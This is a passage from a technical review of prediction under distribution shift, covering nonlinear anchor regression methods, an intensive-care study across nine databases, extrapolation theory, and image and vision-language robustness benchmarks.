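This risk is 8.39 at t = −√5, the limit of the linear guarantee for γ = 5, and 120 at t = −10. A straight line with slope 1 has a risk of 6.28 at every t.

An analyst could treat X and X² as separate predictors, which makes the model linear again. The linear argument then covers shifts added to these two features. However, the training hospitals all have the same average X², so X² is an unseen direction, and almost any real change in dosing policy shifts it. A shift in the dose can therefore be in a seen direction while the resulting shift in the model's features is in an unseen one.

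Some nonlinear methods do have guarantees. Londschien and colleagues cite a 2025 guarantee by Sola, Bühlmann and Shen for models that use a nonlinear embedding (a transformed version of the predictors). *Boosted Control Functions* (2023) proposes a stronger form of invariance than anchor regression's, and claims that this invariance ensures generalization to new distributions even if the causal function is nonlinear and the data do not identify it.

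### Constant average residuals

Bühlmann proposed a nonlinear anchor regression that fits f by boosting, which adds up many simple models. In the limit of large γ, the residuals have no correlation with the anchor. In that limit, if the average residual is a linear function of the anchor, it provably stays the same under every intervention on the anchor.

This is weaker than the linear theorem, because predictions can be right on average and still have large errors. The linearity condition always holds for hospital labels, but the result then covers only hospitals that already have a label. In the example above, the average residual is zero at both training hospitals but −9.9 at a new hospital with a shift of 10.

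In one of Bühlmann's simulations, the outcome depended on two of ten predictors through a function with steps. The penalty reduced the errors considerably even though the means of the test anchors were about ten standard deviations from those in training. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, found a similar gain with their own method and attributed it to the true function continuing as a straight line outside the training range.

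### Ordered and censored outcomes

Squared error does not suit every outcome. Doctors may grade kidney injury as mild, moderate or severe, and survival times are *censored* if a study ends while patients are still alive, because the analyst then knows only a lower limit. Kook and colleagues extended anchor regression to such outcomes with a model that predicts a whole distribution:

P(Y ≤ y | X) = F(θ(y) − Xᵀβ).

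Here F is a fixed distribution function, such as the logistic, and θ is an increasing function that the analyst estimates together with β.

Subtracting a prediction from a grade makes no sense, so the method uses *score residuals*. A score residual is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a constant added to Xᵀβ, evaluated where that constant is zero. It is positive if the outcome is higher than the model expected. For ordered grades and a logistic F, it works out as

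r = P(Y < y | X) + P(Y ≤ y | X) − 1.

If the model gives a patient probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for mild, moderate and severe injury, the score residual is −0.5 if the injury is mild, 0.3 if it is moderate and 0.8 if it is severe. Its average under these probabilities is zero, as for an ordinary residual. The analyst does not have to discard censored survival times, because they have score residuals too.

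The method minimizes the average negative log-likelihood plus ξ times the average of (P_A r)². With a Gaussian outcome of constant variance and a linear model, this is ordinary anchor regression with ξ = (γ − 1)/2. For the general case, Kook and colleagues prove only the counterpart of Bühlmann's result, that the average score residual stays constant in the limit of large ξ. This limit does not identify the causal coefficients, even when the anchor is a valid instrument.

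They tested the method on median house prices in 506 census tracts in and around Boston, leaving out one of 92 towns or districts at a time. A moderate penalty improved the predictions for the three hardest districts (Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End) and made them worse for most of the others. Prices in the data are capped at $50,000. When the model treated the capped prices as censored, the three districts became easier to predict and the benefit of the penalty shrank slightly, so part of the benefit probably came from compensating for a poor model of the prices.

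In simulations with ordered outcomes, a strong penalty improved performance when the test shift was clearly larger than the training shifts. It hurt performance when the anchor had a strong effect in training and the test shift was no larger than the training shifts.

### Kernel anchor regression

A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two observations are. Kernel methods predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training observations, which amounts to a linear model on a very large set of features. Shi and Xu (2022), in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery via Kernel Anchor Regression*, apply the anchor penalty to such features of both the predictors and the anchor. Their preferred algorithm splits the data into three parts:

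1. On one part, it learns to predict the features of X from the anchor.
2. On another, it learns to predict Y from the anchor.
3. On the last part, it multiplies the predicted components by √γ, leaves the remainders unchanged, and fits a ridge regression of the transformed outcome on the transformed features.

Shi and Xu prove that this estimator is *consistent*, meaning it approaches the solution for unlimited data as the sample grows. With m observations in the last part and enough in the others, the gap between its objective and the minimum can shrink at the rate m^(−bc/(bc+1)). Here b is larger if a few features contain most of the variation, and c is larger if the target function is smoother. Under their conditions, the exponent lies between −1/2 and −1.

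Consistency guarantees that the estimator finds the minimum of the objective under the training distribution, but not that this minimum equals the worst-case risk under a change in dose. Shi and Xu also give conditions under which the solution is the causal function. For example, this holds at γ = 0 if there is no hidden confounder, and in the limit of large γ if the anchor has no net effect on the outcome except through the predictors.

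In simulations, the methods were trained on observations with negative anchor values and tested on the rest, and then the reverse. Kernel anchor regression had the lowest prediction error, and its error changed least between the two directions. It also did better than linear anchor regression and the other kernel methods at predicting medical spending from the amount people smoked, when trained on men and tested on women. The anchor in that test was the age at which people last smoked, so a change from men to women was not the kind of shift that the penalty targets.

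### Anchor boosting

*Gradient boosting* builds a prediction from many small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, by yes-or-no questions about the predictors, and adds one number to the prediction for everyone in a leaf. Londschien and colleagues adapted the technique to anchor regression. Their algorithm, *anchor boosting*, starts from the average outcome and then repeats three steps:

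1. It computes a target for each patient, r + (γ − 1)P_A r. With hospital labels, this is the patient's residual plus γ − 1 times the hospital's average residual.
2. It fits a small tree to these targets, which determines the leaves.
3. It chooses the leaf values that minimize the anchor objective exactly for this tree, and adds a fraction of the tree, typically a tenth, to the prediction.

The exact minimization in step 3 is the main difference from Bühlmann's version. Using the average target as a leaf's value instead can overshoot. Suppose a leaf contains all of one hospital's patients and no others, and each has a residual of 1. Raising their predictions by 1 would remove the error, but their target is γ. With γ = 50 and a learning rate (the fraction of each tree that is added) of 0.1, the predictions rise by 5. The residuals go from 1 to −4, and the next step moves them even further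 from zero. When Londschien and colleagues used average targets as leaf values, they needed a much smaller learning rate. Even at rates of 0.001 or less, the algorithm diverged whenever γ was 50 or more.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Londschien and colleagues replace squared error with the negative log-likelihood and use score residuals in the penalty. They take F to be the Gaussian distribution function because this makes the objective convex, whereas the logistic function can make it non-convex. Training 1,000 trees on a million observations takes 30 to 60 seconds on a 32-core computer. Ulmer and Scheidegger proposed an *anchor forest* in 2025 that chooses each tree's splits to minimize the anchor loss directly, but Londschien and colleagues considered it too slow for data of this size.

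They state that anchor boosting has no formal robustness guarantee. Trees predict constant values outside the training range, so their predictions stay within the range of past outcomes but can still be wrong.

### The intensive-care study

Londschien and colleagues applied linear anchor regression and anchor boosting to about 10 million observations of 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases. Earlier work in intensive care had found that many methods for generalizing to new hospitals did little better than simple baselines.

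| Database | Source | Years | Patient stays | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 US hospitals | 2015–2016 | 188,257 | Core |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston | 2008–2022 | 93,679 | Core |
| MIMIC-III (older records) | Boston | 2001–2008 | 34,154 | Core |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,586 | Core |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 2013–2021 | 27,115 | Core |
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 2003–2016 | 22,897 | Core |
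| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 2020–2022 | 28,150 | Test only |
| PICdb | Children's hospital in Zhejiang, China | 2010–2018 | 13,516 | Test only |
| Zigong | Patients with suspected infection in Zigong, China | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | Test only |

The researchers expected the last three databases to differ most from the rest, because of their patients or the variables they record, and used them only for testing. They trained models on all six core databases to test on these three, and on five core databases at a time to test on the sixth. The anchor was the database label.

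The models predicted four outcomes. Two were blood values on a logarithmic scale, lactate 4 hours ahead and creatinine 24 hours ahead. The other two were the onset of circulatory failure within 8 hours and of severe kidney injury within 48 hours. Each model used 100 to 200 predictors that summarized a patient's recent measurements and treatments.

For creatinine, anchor boosting with γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% on the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and the children's hospital. For kidney injury, the researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events. Anchor boosting improved it by about 1% on some databases and about 4% on the children's hospital. For the other two outcomes, the penalty helped on some databases, often those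 reserved for testing.

These gains assume a good choice of γ. An analyst using cross-validation would often have missed some of them, because it chose values too small for the most unusual hospitals.

A 1% reduction in error is hard to interpret, so Londschien and colleagues also asked how many patients from the target database a locally trained model would need to match each anchor model. The best γ roughly doubled this number for boosting on MIMIC-III and for the linear model on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. At the children's hospital, it reduced error the most but only modestly increased the number of patients needed, as fewer than 100 were enough to match any of the models there. They conclude that the methods help most on the most dissimilar databases, which the reductions in error support more clearly than the patient numbers do.

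#### Violated assumptions

The linear theorem assumes that the databases differ only by additive shifts. In these data, the error varied much more between databases than with γ, even for models tested on the database they were trained on. Some hospitals' patients are harder to predict, so the database with the largest error may not have the largest shift.

Londschien and colleagues also tried anchors other than the database label. One set combined the label with the type of admission, insurance, ward and year. Another used the patient's identity, and a third used diagnosis codes. Hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the illness and its treatment influence them, which violates the requirement that nothing else in the model causes the anchor. With every anchor, linear anchor regression with a suitable γ still reduced the error in predicting lactate on SICdb, NWICU and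 the children's hospital. Boosting showed a similar but noisier pattern. So the penalty can be useful when the theorem does not apply, but γ then no longer measures how large a shift the model can withstand.

The best γ for the linear model also fell by a factor of about ten whenever the researchers made the conventional penalty on the coefficients ten times as strong. They know of no explanation for this. They found no clear relation of this kind for boosting.

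#### When local data become available

A new hospital soon has some records of its own. Londschien and colleagues used them to adjust the existing models. For the linear model, they minimized

Σ (y − Xᵀb)² + α‖b − b_source‖²

over the new hospital's patients, where b_source holds the coefficients learned elsewhere and a larger α keeps b closer to them. For boosting, they kept each tree's questions and replaced its leaf values by a weighted average of the old values and new ones estimated from local data.

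The best approach depended on the number of local patients:

- With very few, the external model did best without any adjustment.
- With more, adjusting the external model did best.
- With a large number, a model trained only on local data did best, and the external data no longer helped.

For the five core databases other than SICdb, the external data were about as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. They stopped being useful once there were about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For lactate and creatinine at the children's hospital, they were as useful as data from only about 100 local patients. The researchers extrapolated some of these figures by extending the performance curves beyond the number of patients in a database.

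Based on these numbers, collecting data from 100 patients at a very unusual hospital may work as well as combining anchor regularization with hundreds of thousands of external records. Robust prediction is therefore most useful at such a hospital before it has collected that data.

### Neural networks and minibatches

A neural network usually learns from *minibatches*, small random samples of the training data, and adjusts its weights after each one. Each minibatch contains few patients from any one hospital, so the anchor penalty computed from it is noisy and biased.

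Minibatches cause the same bias as small environments. Suppose a minibatch contains 16 patients from each hospital, and the residuals at one hospital have variance σ² and a true mean μ of 0.1σ. The expected square of the minibatch mean is then 0.0725σ², of which 86% is noise. A nominal γ of 16 has an effective strength of about 8.3, and no γ can have an effective strength above 16. This cap depends on the size of the minibatch, so adding records to the training set does not raise it.

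An analyst can remove the bias by splitting each hospital's part of the minibatch into two halves and multiplying their means, because the expected product of two independent means is μ². But in the example the product's standard deviation is about 13 times μ², so training needs many small steps to average out the noise.

Another option is to keep a running average of each hospital's residuals over many minibatches. This reduces the noise, but the residuals change as the network learns, so an average that includes old ones can keep pushing the predictions up at a hospital where they are already too high.

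Large networks can also fit the training data almost perfectly, which makes the training residuals and the penalty close to zero whatever γ is. The network may still make systematic errors at a new hospital, or even on new patients from the training hospitals. Stopping training early or computing the penalty on separate data can keep the penalty informative, but neither restores the worst-case identity. Anchor boosting avoids the minibatch problem because at every step it computes each database's average residual from all of that database's training data.

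### Anchor Data Augmentation

Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, use the anchor transformation to create additional training examples instead of a penalty. Their method groups similar observations into clusters and treats the cluster label as the anchor. For each minibatch, it draws a random γ between 1/α and α, where α is a number that the analyst chooses, and replaces every example (x, y) by

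x̃ = x̄ + (x − x̄)/√γ and ỹ = ȳ + (y − ȳ)/√γ,

where x̄ and ȳ are the cluster's averages in the minibatch. A γ above 1 moves examples towards the centre of their cluster, and a γ below 1 moves them away from it.

With a linear model and exact cluster averages, training on these examples is equivalent to anchor regression with γ = (α − 1/α)/(2 ln α). For α = 10, γ is only about 2.15, so the added robustness is mild. The clusters are also derived from the data, so they are not an outside cause of the predictors, and they need not differ in the ways that hospitals do.

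The transformation roughly preserves a nonlinear relation if the points in each cluster are close together. For example, if y = x², γ = 4 and a cluster contains x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, the second point moves to x̃ = 1.05 and ỹ = 1.11, close to the correct y of 1.1025. If the cluster contains x = −1 and x = 1 instead, the second point moves to x̃ = 0.5 and ỹ = 1, but the correct y is 0.25.

Schneider and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with other ways of mixing examples. The table lists its results on data from new domains, averaged over three runs.

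| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Anchor Data Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-game players, with skill levels as domains | Average error | 6.147 | 5.301 |
| Computer-game players, with skill levels as domains | Error in the worst domain | 7.906 | 6.877 |
| Crime rates | Average error | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Crime rates | Error in the worst domain | 0.170 | 0.156 |
| Drug binding | Average correlation (higher is better) | 0.483 | 0.493 |
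| Altered clothing images | Average error | 0.164 | 0.175 |

Anchor Data Augmentation reduced the error by about 14% on the game data and by less on crime rates, but increased it on the images. Schneider and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of its main competitor, C-Mixup, which mixes pairs of examples with similar outcomes. C-Mixup's published average error on the game data, 5.201, is slightly lower than Anchor Data Augmentation's.

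### Proofs and empirical gains

The table groups the versions by the strongest support described above.

| Support | Version | What the support covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robustness | Linear anchor regression | Worst-case squared error under bounded additive shifts in seen directions |
| Proved robustness | Nonlinear embedding (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen) | Robustness for models that use the embedding |
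| Proved robustness of the average residual only | Nonlinear anchor regression (Bühlmann) | Constant average residual in the limit of large γ, if it is linear in the anchor |
| Proved robustness of the average residual only | Distributional anchor regression (Kook and colleagues) | The same for score residuals |
| Proved consistency | Kernel anchor regression (Shi and Xu) | Convergence to the minimum of the training objective |
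| Empirical gain only | Anchor boosting (Londschien and colleagues) | Lower errors on several intensive-care databases with a suitable γ |
| Empirical gain only | Anchor Data Augmentation (Schneider and colleagues) | Lower errors on some tasks and higher errors on others |

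## How error grows when nonlinear models leave the training range

In a linear system, the risk that a shift adds grows with the square of the shift's size, so an analyst can calculate the error at a large shift from the errors at small ones. This calculation can fail in a nonlinear system as soon as the predictors leave the training range. Predictions there depend on an assumption about how the curve continues, which the analyst may state openly or make unknowingly by choosing a method.

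### Why extrapolation needs a restricted function class

Christiansen and colleagues study systems of the form

X = g(A) + h₂(H, ε_X)

Y = f(X) + h₁(H, ε_Y),

where the causal function f may be curved. The *training range* is the set of predictor values that can occur in training. Generalization is possible, in their definition, if a single prediction function comes arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case risk in every such system that fits the training distribution.

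Some interventions make this impossible even when every equation is linear. For example, if a new hospital sets each dose in proportion to the unrecorded part of the patient's illness, outcomes there depend on the scale of that hidden variable, which cannot be determined from the training data. An intervention avoids this problem if it makes the predictors independent of the hidden confounder, as a randomized trial does, or if it leaves the confounder's influence on the predictors unchanged, as an additive shift does.

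For both kinds, generalization is possible in nonlinear systems if the training data identify f throughout the training range and the intervention keeps the predictors within that range. This covers a hospital that gives high doses more often than the training hospitals did, as long as those hospitals sometimes gave doses that high.

Outside the training range, generalization is impossible if f can be any continuous function. If the training doses run from 0 to 8, two functions that match up to 8 fit the data equally well, even if one keeps rising after 8 and the other falls. Christiansen and colleagues prove that for any prediction function and any number c, there is a system consistent with the training data in which that function's worst-case risk is at least c above the lowest achievable worst-case risk. This holds for every training method and any amount of data, even if the analyst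 knows f exactly between 0 and 8.

A similar result holds for the anchor. Suppose f is linear, but the anchor acts on the predictor through an unknown continuous function g. An anchor value outside the training range can then move the predictor by any amount. If there is a hidden confounder, every prediction function except f can have arbitrarily large error, because only f's error does not depend on how far the predictor moves. This is one reason anchor regression extends to nonlinear systems only under strong assumptions.

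### Linear continuation

Generalization becomes possible again if the values of f inside the training range determine f everywhere. This is true of linear functions, and of smooth functions that continue beyond the range as a straight line with the slope they have at its edge. Christiansen and colleagues base their method, NILE, on the second class. It uses an instrumental variable to estimate a smooth curve inside the range, then extends the curve linearly.

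If a model extends a curve as a straight line beyond the training range, the resulting error can't be detected from the training data. Suppose the true effect of a drug is f(x) = x − 0.05x² and the training doses again run from 0 to 8. At a dose of 8, f is 4.8 and its slope is 0.2. A straight line that continues from there with the same slope is too high by 0.05δ² at a distance δ beyond the edge, which is 0.2 at a dose of 10, 0.8 at 12 and 3.2 at 16. The squared error therefore grows with the fourth power of the distance, whereas in a linear system it grows with the square.

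An analyst who does not want to assume a shape for f can assume a limit K on its slope. Two functions that satisfy this limit and agree inside the training range can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if all interventions remove the confounding, a function that equals f inside the range has a worst-case risk at most 4K²δ² above the lowest achievable risk. This bound grows with the square of the distance, as the best achievable risk does in the linear theorem for unseen directions. With K = 1, the bound is 64 at a dose of 12, where δ = 4, so it is informative only near the edge of the range.

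### Noise that reaches beyond the range

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, obtain extrapolation from an assumption about noise. Most regression models add the noise to the outcome, Y = g(X) + η. Theirs adds it to the predictor:

Y = g(X + η).

A drug's recorded dose can differ from the amount that reaches the bloodstream. Suppose the outcome at a recorded dose of x is g(x + η), where g is increasing and η is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The median outcome is then g(x), and the 97.7th percentile is g(x + 2). The highest outcomes at a dose of 8 therefore contain information about g at 10, although no patient has a recorded dose of 10. If the noise were added to the outcome instead, outcomes at a dose of 8 would vary around g(8) and contain no information about higher doses.

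To use this information, a model has to fit the whole distribution of outcomes and not just its average. Engression does so with a neural network g(x, ε) that turns a predictor value and a random number ε into a random outcome. Training minimizes

E[|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|],

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term favours outcomes close to the real ones, and the second favours spread, so that the network does not simply produce the median every time. The minimum is at the true distribution of outcomes.

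Shen and Meinshausen prove that the distributions inside the training range determine those outside it if g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable and the noise has no upper or lower limit. If the noise is instead added to the outcome, two models whose g meets the same conditions can agree inside the range but differ by any amount outside it.

The assumption requires the noise to be independent of the predictor, which excludes a hidden confounder like the one in the toy example. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In the Gaussian example, only about one patient in 30,000 at a dose of 8 has an outcome that reflects g at 12 or more, so in practice the data inform g only a short way past the edge of the training range. If the noise has a maximum size, the data give no information about g beyond that distance from the edge. An analyst can partly check the assumption inside the training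 range, because it implies that outcomes vary more where g is steeper, but the noise could still behave differently outside.

In one test, Shen and Meinshausen predicted one air pollutant from another after training on the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. They fitted networks with three to nine layers, ten times each, by engression and by least squares. Both methods did well inside the training range. Beyond it, engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance and then diverged moderately, while the least-squares predictions varied widely between runs, especially for networks with many layers.

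### What a severity level measures

Most deep-learning evidence about the size of shifts comes from images. A benchmark distorts test photographs at several levels of severity and records a model's accuracy at each. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses these levels only to rank shifts by severity. In one of its data sets, each level adds 0.08 to the standard deviation of the pixel noise, and in another it rotates the image by a further 10 degrees, so the same level in both does not mean the same amount of shift. In anchor regression, by contrast, √γ gives the strength of a shift as a multiple of a measured length.

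Even the levels of a single distortion can be unevenly spaced. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) has six artificial distortions with five levels each. One of them, Glitched, displaces parts of the image sideways by 8%, 32%, 50%, 128% and 200% of the image's width, and also changes more regions and moves the colours further apart at each level. All three settings change least between levels 2 and 3, where a large network's accuracy fell most. The researchers also tuned the levels so that accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to guessing, for either people or a standard model. A steep fall in accuracy between the first level and the last is therefore partly a result of the design.

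Severity levels are even less reliable for comparing different distortions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 distorted settings. On a set of 869 questions, strong darkening lowered average accuracy across nine models by 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest level of glass blur, which scrambles fine detail, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the image upside down, which has no severity level, lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 distortions did at their highest level.

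Shift can also be measured by how easily a small model distinguishes the test data from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses the average probability such a model assigns to test examples being from the test set. The score is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the model separates them perfectly. It puts different kinds of shift on one scale, but all shifts large enough for perfect separation get the same score. It also measures how detectable a shift is, which can differ from how much the shift matters for the task.

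### Reading an error curve

The table shows the accuracy of a large vision transformer on four of the LAION-C distortions. The network was pretrained on web images and then trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It chose among 16 categories, so guessing would give about 6%, and it scored 99.8% on undistorted images. The last column gives its accuracy after further training on more than 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions.

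| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines | 79.9% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 95.9% | 86.2% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Mosaic | 89.0% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 14.3% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 99.7% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 56.6% | 92.5% |

Accuracy declines gradually for vertical lines. For the luminance checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares, it falls by 9 points over the first four levels and by 34 at the fifth. A finer scale might show a gradual decline instead of this apparent threshold, because the range of brightness changes also widens much more at the fifth level than at the fourth.

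The mosaic curve levels off because accuracy is already close to guessing. This floor comes from the measure, and squared error on an unbounded outcome has no equivalent. A less obvious floor is the model's accuracy without the image. On a harder set of questions in Saxena and colleagues' study, one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered 31.5% correctly with the images, 24.4% without them, and 24.1% under the distortion that hurt it most. Where such a curve is flat, the model no longer benefits from the image, so the flatness should not be taken as robustness.

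Average accuracy can also understate how much a model's behaviour changes, because opposite changes partly cancel out. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), stronger distortion did more damage to originally correct answers but moved some originally wrong ones towards the correct option. The paper attributes these improvements to unstable predictions.

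The last column of the table helps to separate errors caused by unfamiliar distortions from errors caused by lost information. After training on the distortions, the same network reached 90% on images with vertical lines at level 5, so most of the information needed to recognize them was still present. Most of its earlier errors therefore came from unfamiliarity. For the mosaic, some of the information was probably lost.

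### Drift towards a constant prediction

Trained networks often behave in a regular way outside their training range, even though the impossibility results allow them to do anything there. Kang and colleagues found that predictions move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For squared error this is the average training outcome, and for a classifier it is the share of each category in the training data. They observed the pattern on eight data sets of images and text, with three loss functions and two types of network.

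One proposed explanation is that training inputs produce signals that lie mostly in a few directions, and the weights of the later layers respond to those directions. The signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly outside them, so it shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds, which together come close to the best constant prediction. Measurements on two image data sets supported each step, and a theorem for simplified networks shows that the signal can shrink in this way.

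If outcomes have about the same distribution in the test data as in training, a model whose predictions drift towards the training average will do about as badly as one that ignores the input, but no worse. If the shift also moves the outcomes, the error keeps growing. For example, a network that reverts to the average risk in its training data will underestimate risk at a hospital with far sicker patients, and the error will grow with severity.

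Drift toward a constant prediction can also be useful if that constant is a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten categories, always naming the same one gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. The network declined more often as noise increased. An ordinary classifier, whose constant prediction does not include declining, almost never declined.

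These regular patterns seem to conflict with the scattered predictions in Shen and Meinshausen's air-quality test. The number of predictors may explain the difference, since Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs with many dimensions, such as images, and the air-quality networks had only one predictor. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network. Because they do not know in general when the drift will occur, it is a tendency to check for rather than a guarantee.

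### Models that withstand mild shifts and fail under stronger ones

In 2023, Li, Hong and colleagues tested whether robustness to mild noise extends to slightly stronger noise. They trained networks on handwritten digits that were either clean or had the lowest of ten noise levels, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to generalize across environments. The table shows some of their results. Each figure is the average result for the three models, out of 20 per method, that did best at level 4.

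| Network | Method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.37 million parameters) | Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small | Group DRO | 74.0% | 50.3% | 29.9% |
| Small | CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small | Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) | Ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

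The ResNet-50 models trained ordinarily and with spectral decoupling differ by 0.4 points at level 4 and by 21.7 at level 6. Testing only up to level 4 would have made them look equally robust. Among the small networks, CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup (training on blends of pairs of images) at level 4 but more than ten points behind it at level 6.

An ordinary network relied on small local details in the image, while one trained with CAD relied more on the overall shape of the digit. Both kinds of feature predict the label almost perfectly in clean images, but noise destroys the local details first. Accuracy drops quickly at the noise level where those details stop being informative, and that level is hard to predict from results under milder noise.

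Training a nonlinear model on strong shifts does not always protect it against mild ones. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled the noise levels in between, but adding strongly rotated digits to the training data could reduce accuracy at the smallest rotations. With photographs altered to look as if taken in the dark, adding the darkest level reduced accuracy at milder levels and on clean images. In a linear system, by contrast, a guarantee for a large shift always includes smaller shifts in the same direction.

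### Shifts that are new to the benchmark but not to the model

A large pretrained model may have already seen many examples of a distortion that a benchmark treats as new. Li, Hong and colleagues found signs of this in CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions. They fitted only a final linear layer to the clean digits, and CLIP matched networks trained from scratch. At the lowest noise level, CLIP fell more than 40 points further behind a network of the same design trained from scratch. Under rotation, it was only slightly worse at small and moderate angles and much better at large ones. The researchers suggest that pixel noise was rare in the pretraining data and rotated images were more common.

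Older benchmarks may no longer test models outside their training range. ImageNet-C, introduced in 2019, tests blur, noise, weather effects and compression, none of which occurred in the ImageNet training images of the time. Li, Klein and colleagues easily found similar images in LAION, a large collection of web images. Many current models score well on ImageNet-C and lose little accuracy as severity increases, but we cannot tell from the scores whether they generalize or have just seen such images in training.

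The LAION-C distortions are meant to restore the distinction. By a standard measure of distance between image sets, LAION is about 70 from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C. The researchers also cite models' lower accuracy on LAION-C as evidence that its distortions are new. This argument is weaker, because familiar distortions can be hard too, and it becomes circular if novelty is then used to explain the low accuracy.

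| Model or person | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 19.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| EVA-G, the best model tested | 67.5% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| Best person | 55.2% |

In studies from around 2018, people did far better than the best networks. Networks have clearly improved since then, even on distortions they had probably never seen, but people still beat every model when the vertical-line distortion is strongest. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o date from 2024, and newer models may do better, though published benchmarks can end up in later training data.

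In terms of anchor regression, web-scale pretraining data cover many directions of shift that would otherwise be unseen. But nobody has a list of these directions or knows how far the data extend in each. An analyst therefore cannot tell whether a model scored well because the shift was small or because the model can handle large shifts.

### Whether mild shifts predict strong ones

Results under mild shifts predict fairly well how models will rank under somewhat stronger shifts of the same kind, but not how large their errors will be. In Li, Hong and colleagues' figures for nine training methods, including those in the table above, the rank correlation between accuracy at noise levels 4 and 6 is 0.93 for the small network and about 0.80 for ResNet-50. However, the accuracy lost between the two levels ranged from 21 to 61 points. The correlation covers only models selected at level 4. In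 the full pool, the models that did best under mild noise often did much worse than others under strong noise.

Some results suggest that models that are better overall also tend to be better on unfamiliar data. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, meaning that about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both benchmarks. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in pretrained models that predict from tabular data. Models pretrained on real data tended to score highest under shift because they were also better on familiar data, but their scores dropped no less than those of other models.

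The connection is much weaker when the strong shift is of a different kind. Saxena and colleagues report each model's largest loss under the mild distortions and its largest loss under any distortion.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Largest loss, mild distortions | Largest loss, all distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 7.0 points | 26.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 6.1 points | 29.4 points |
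| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 10.8 points | 30.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 10.7 points | 32.1 points |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 6.3 points | 33.9 points |

Molmo2-8B has one of the smallest losses under mild distortions but the largest loss overall. Across all nine models in the main comparison, the rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.15. The true correlation could be considerably higher, because there are so few models and their largest losses all lie between 26 and 34 points. Even so, an analyst could not have relied on the mild distortions to choose among these models.

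In another example, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests pretrained robot-control models by changing the scene before or during the task. FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of ordinary trials and 70.1% of trials with changes during the task, while π₀.₅ went from 93.3% to 73.8%. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the object that receives the item was in a new position from the start, and in 29.2% when that object moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of trials when the change came before the task and 60.8% when it came during the task.

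Error also doesn't increase predictably when several shifts are combined. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), average performance tended to fall as the number of simultaneous shifts rose. But models that had learned a misleading correlation in training did so badly when it no longer held that adding further shifts made almost no difference.

Some methods try to predict a model's performance under shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares them and reports that one, called NI, became less effective on two sets of distorted images as the distortion became more severe. But many of the methods still worked on two other data sets with strong shifts, NICO++ and ObjectNet.

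The safest use of a test under mild shifts is to reject models that already fail it. Choosing among the remaining models requires tests under shifts of the kind and strength expected in use. Without such data, any forecast of the error depends on an assumption about how the error curve continues, such as a straight line, monotone noise or a drift towards the average.

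## Proxy objectives that match the target throughout training

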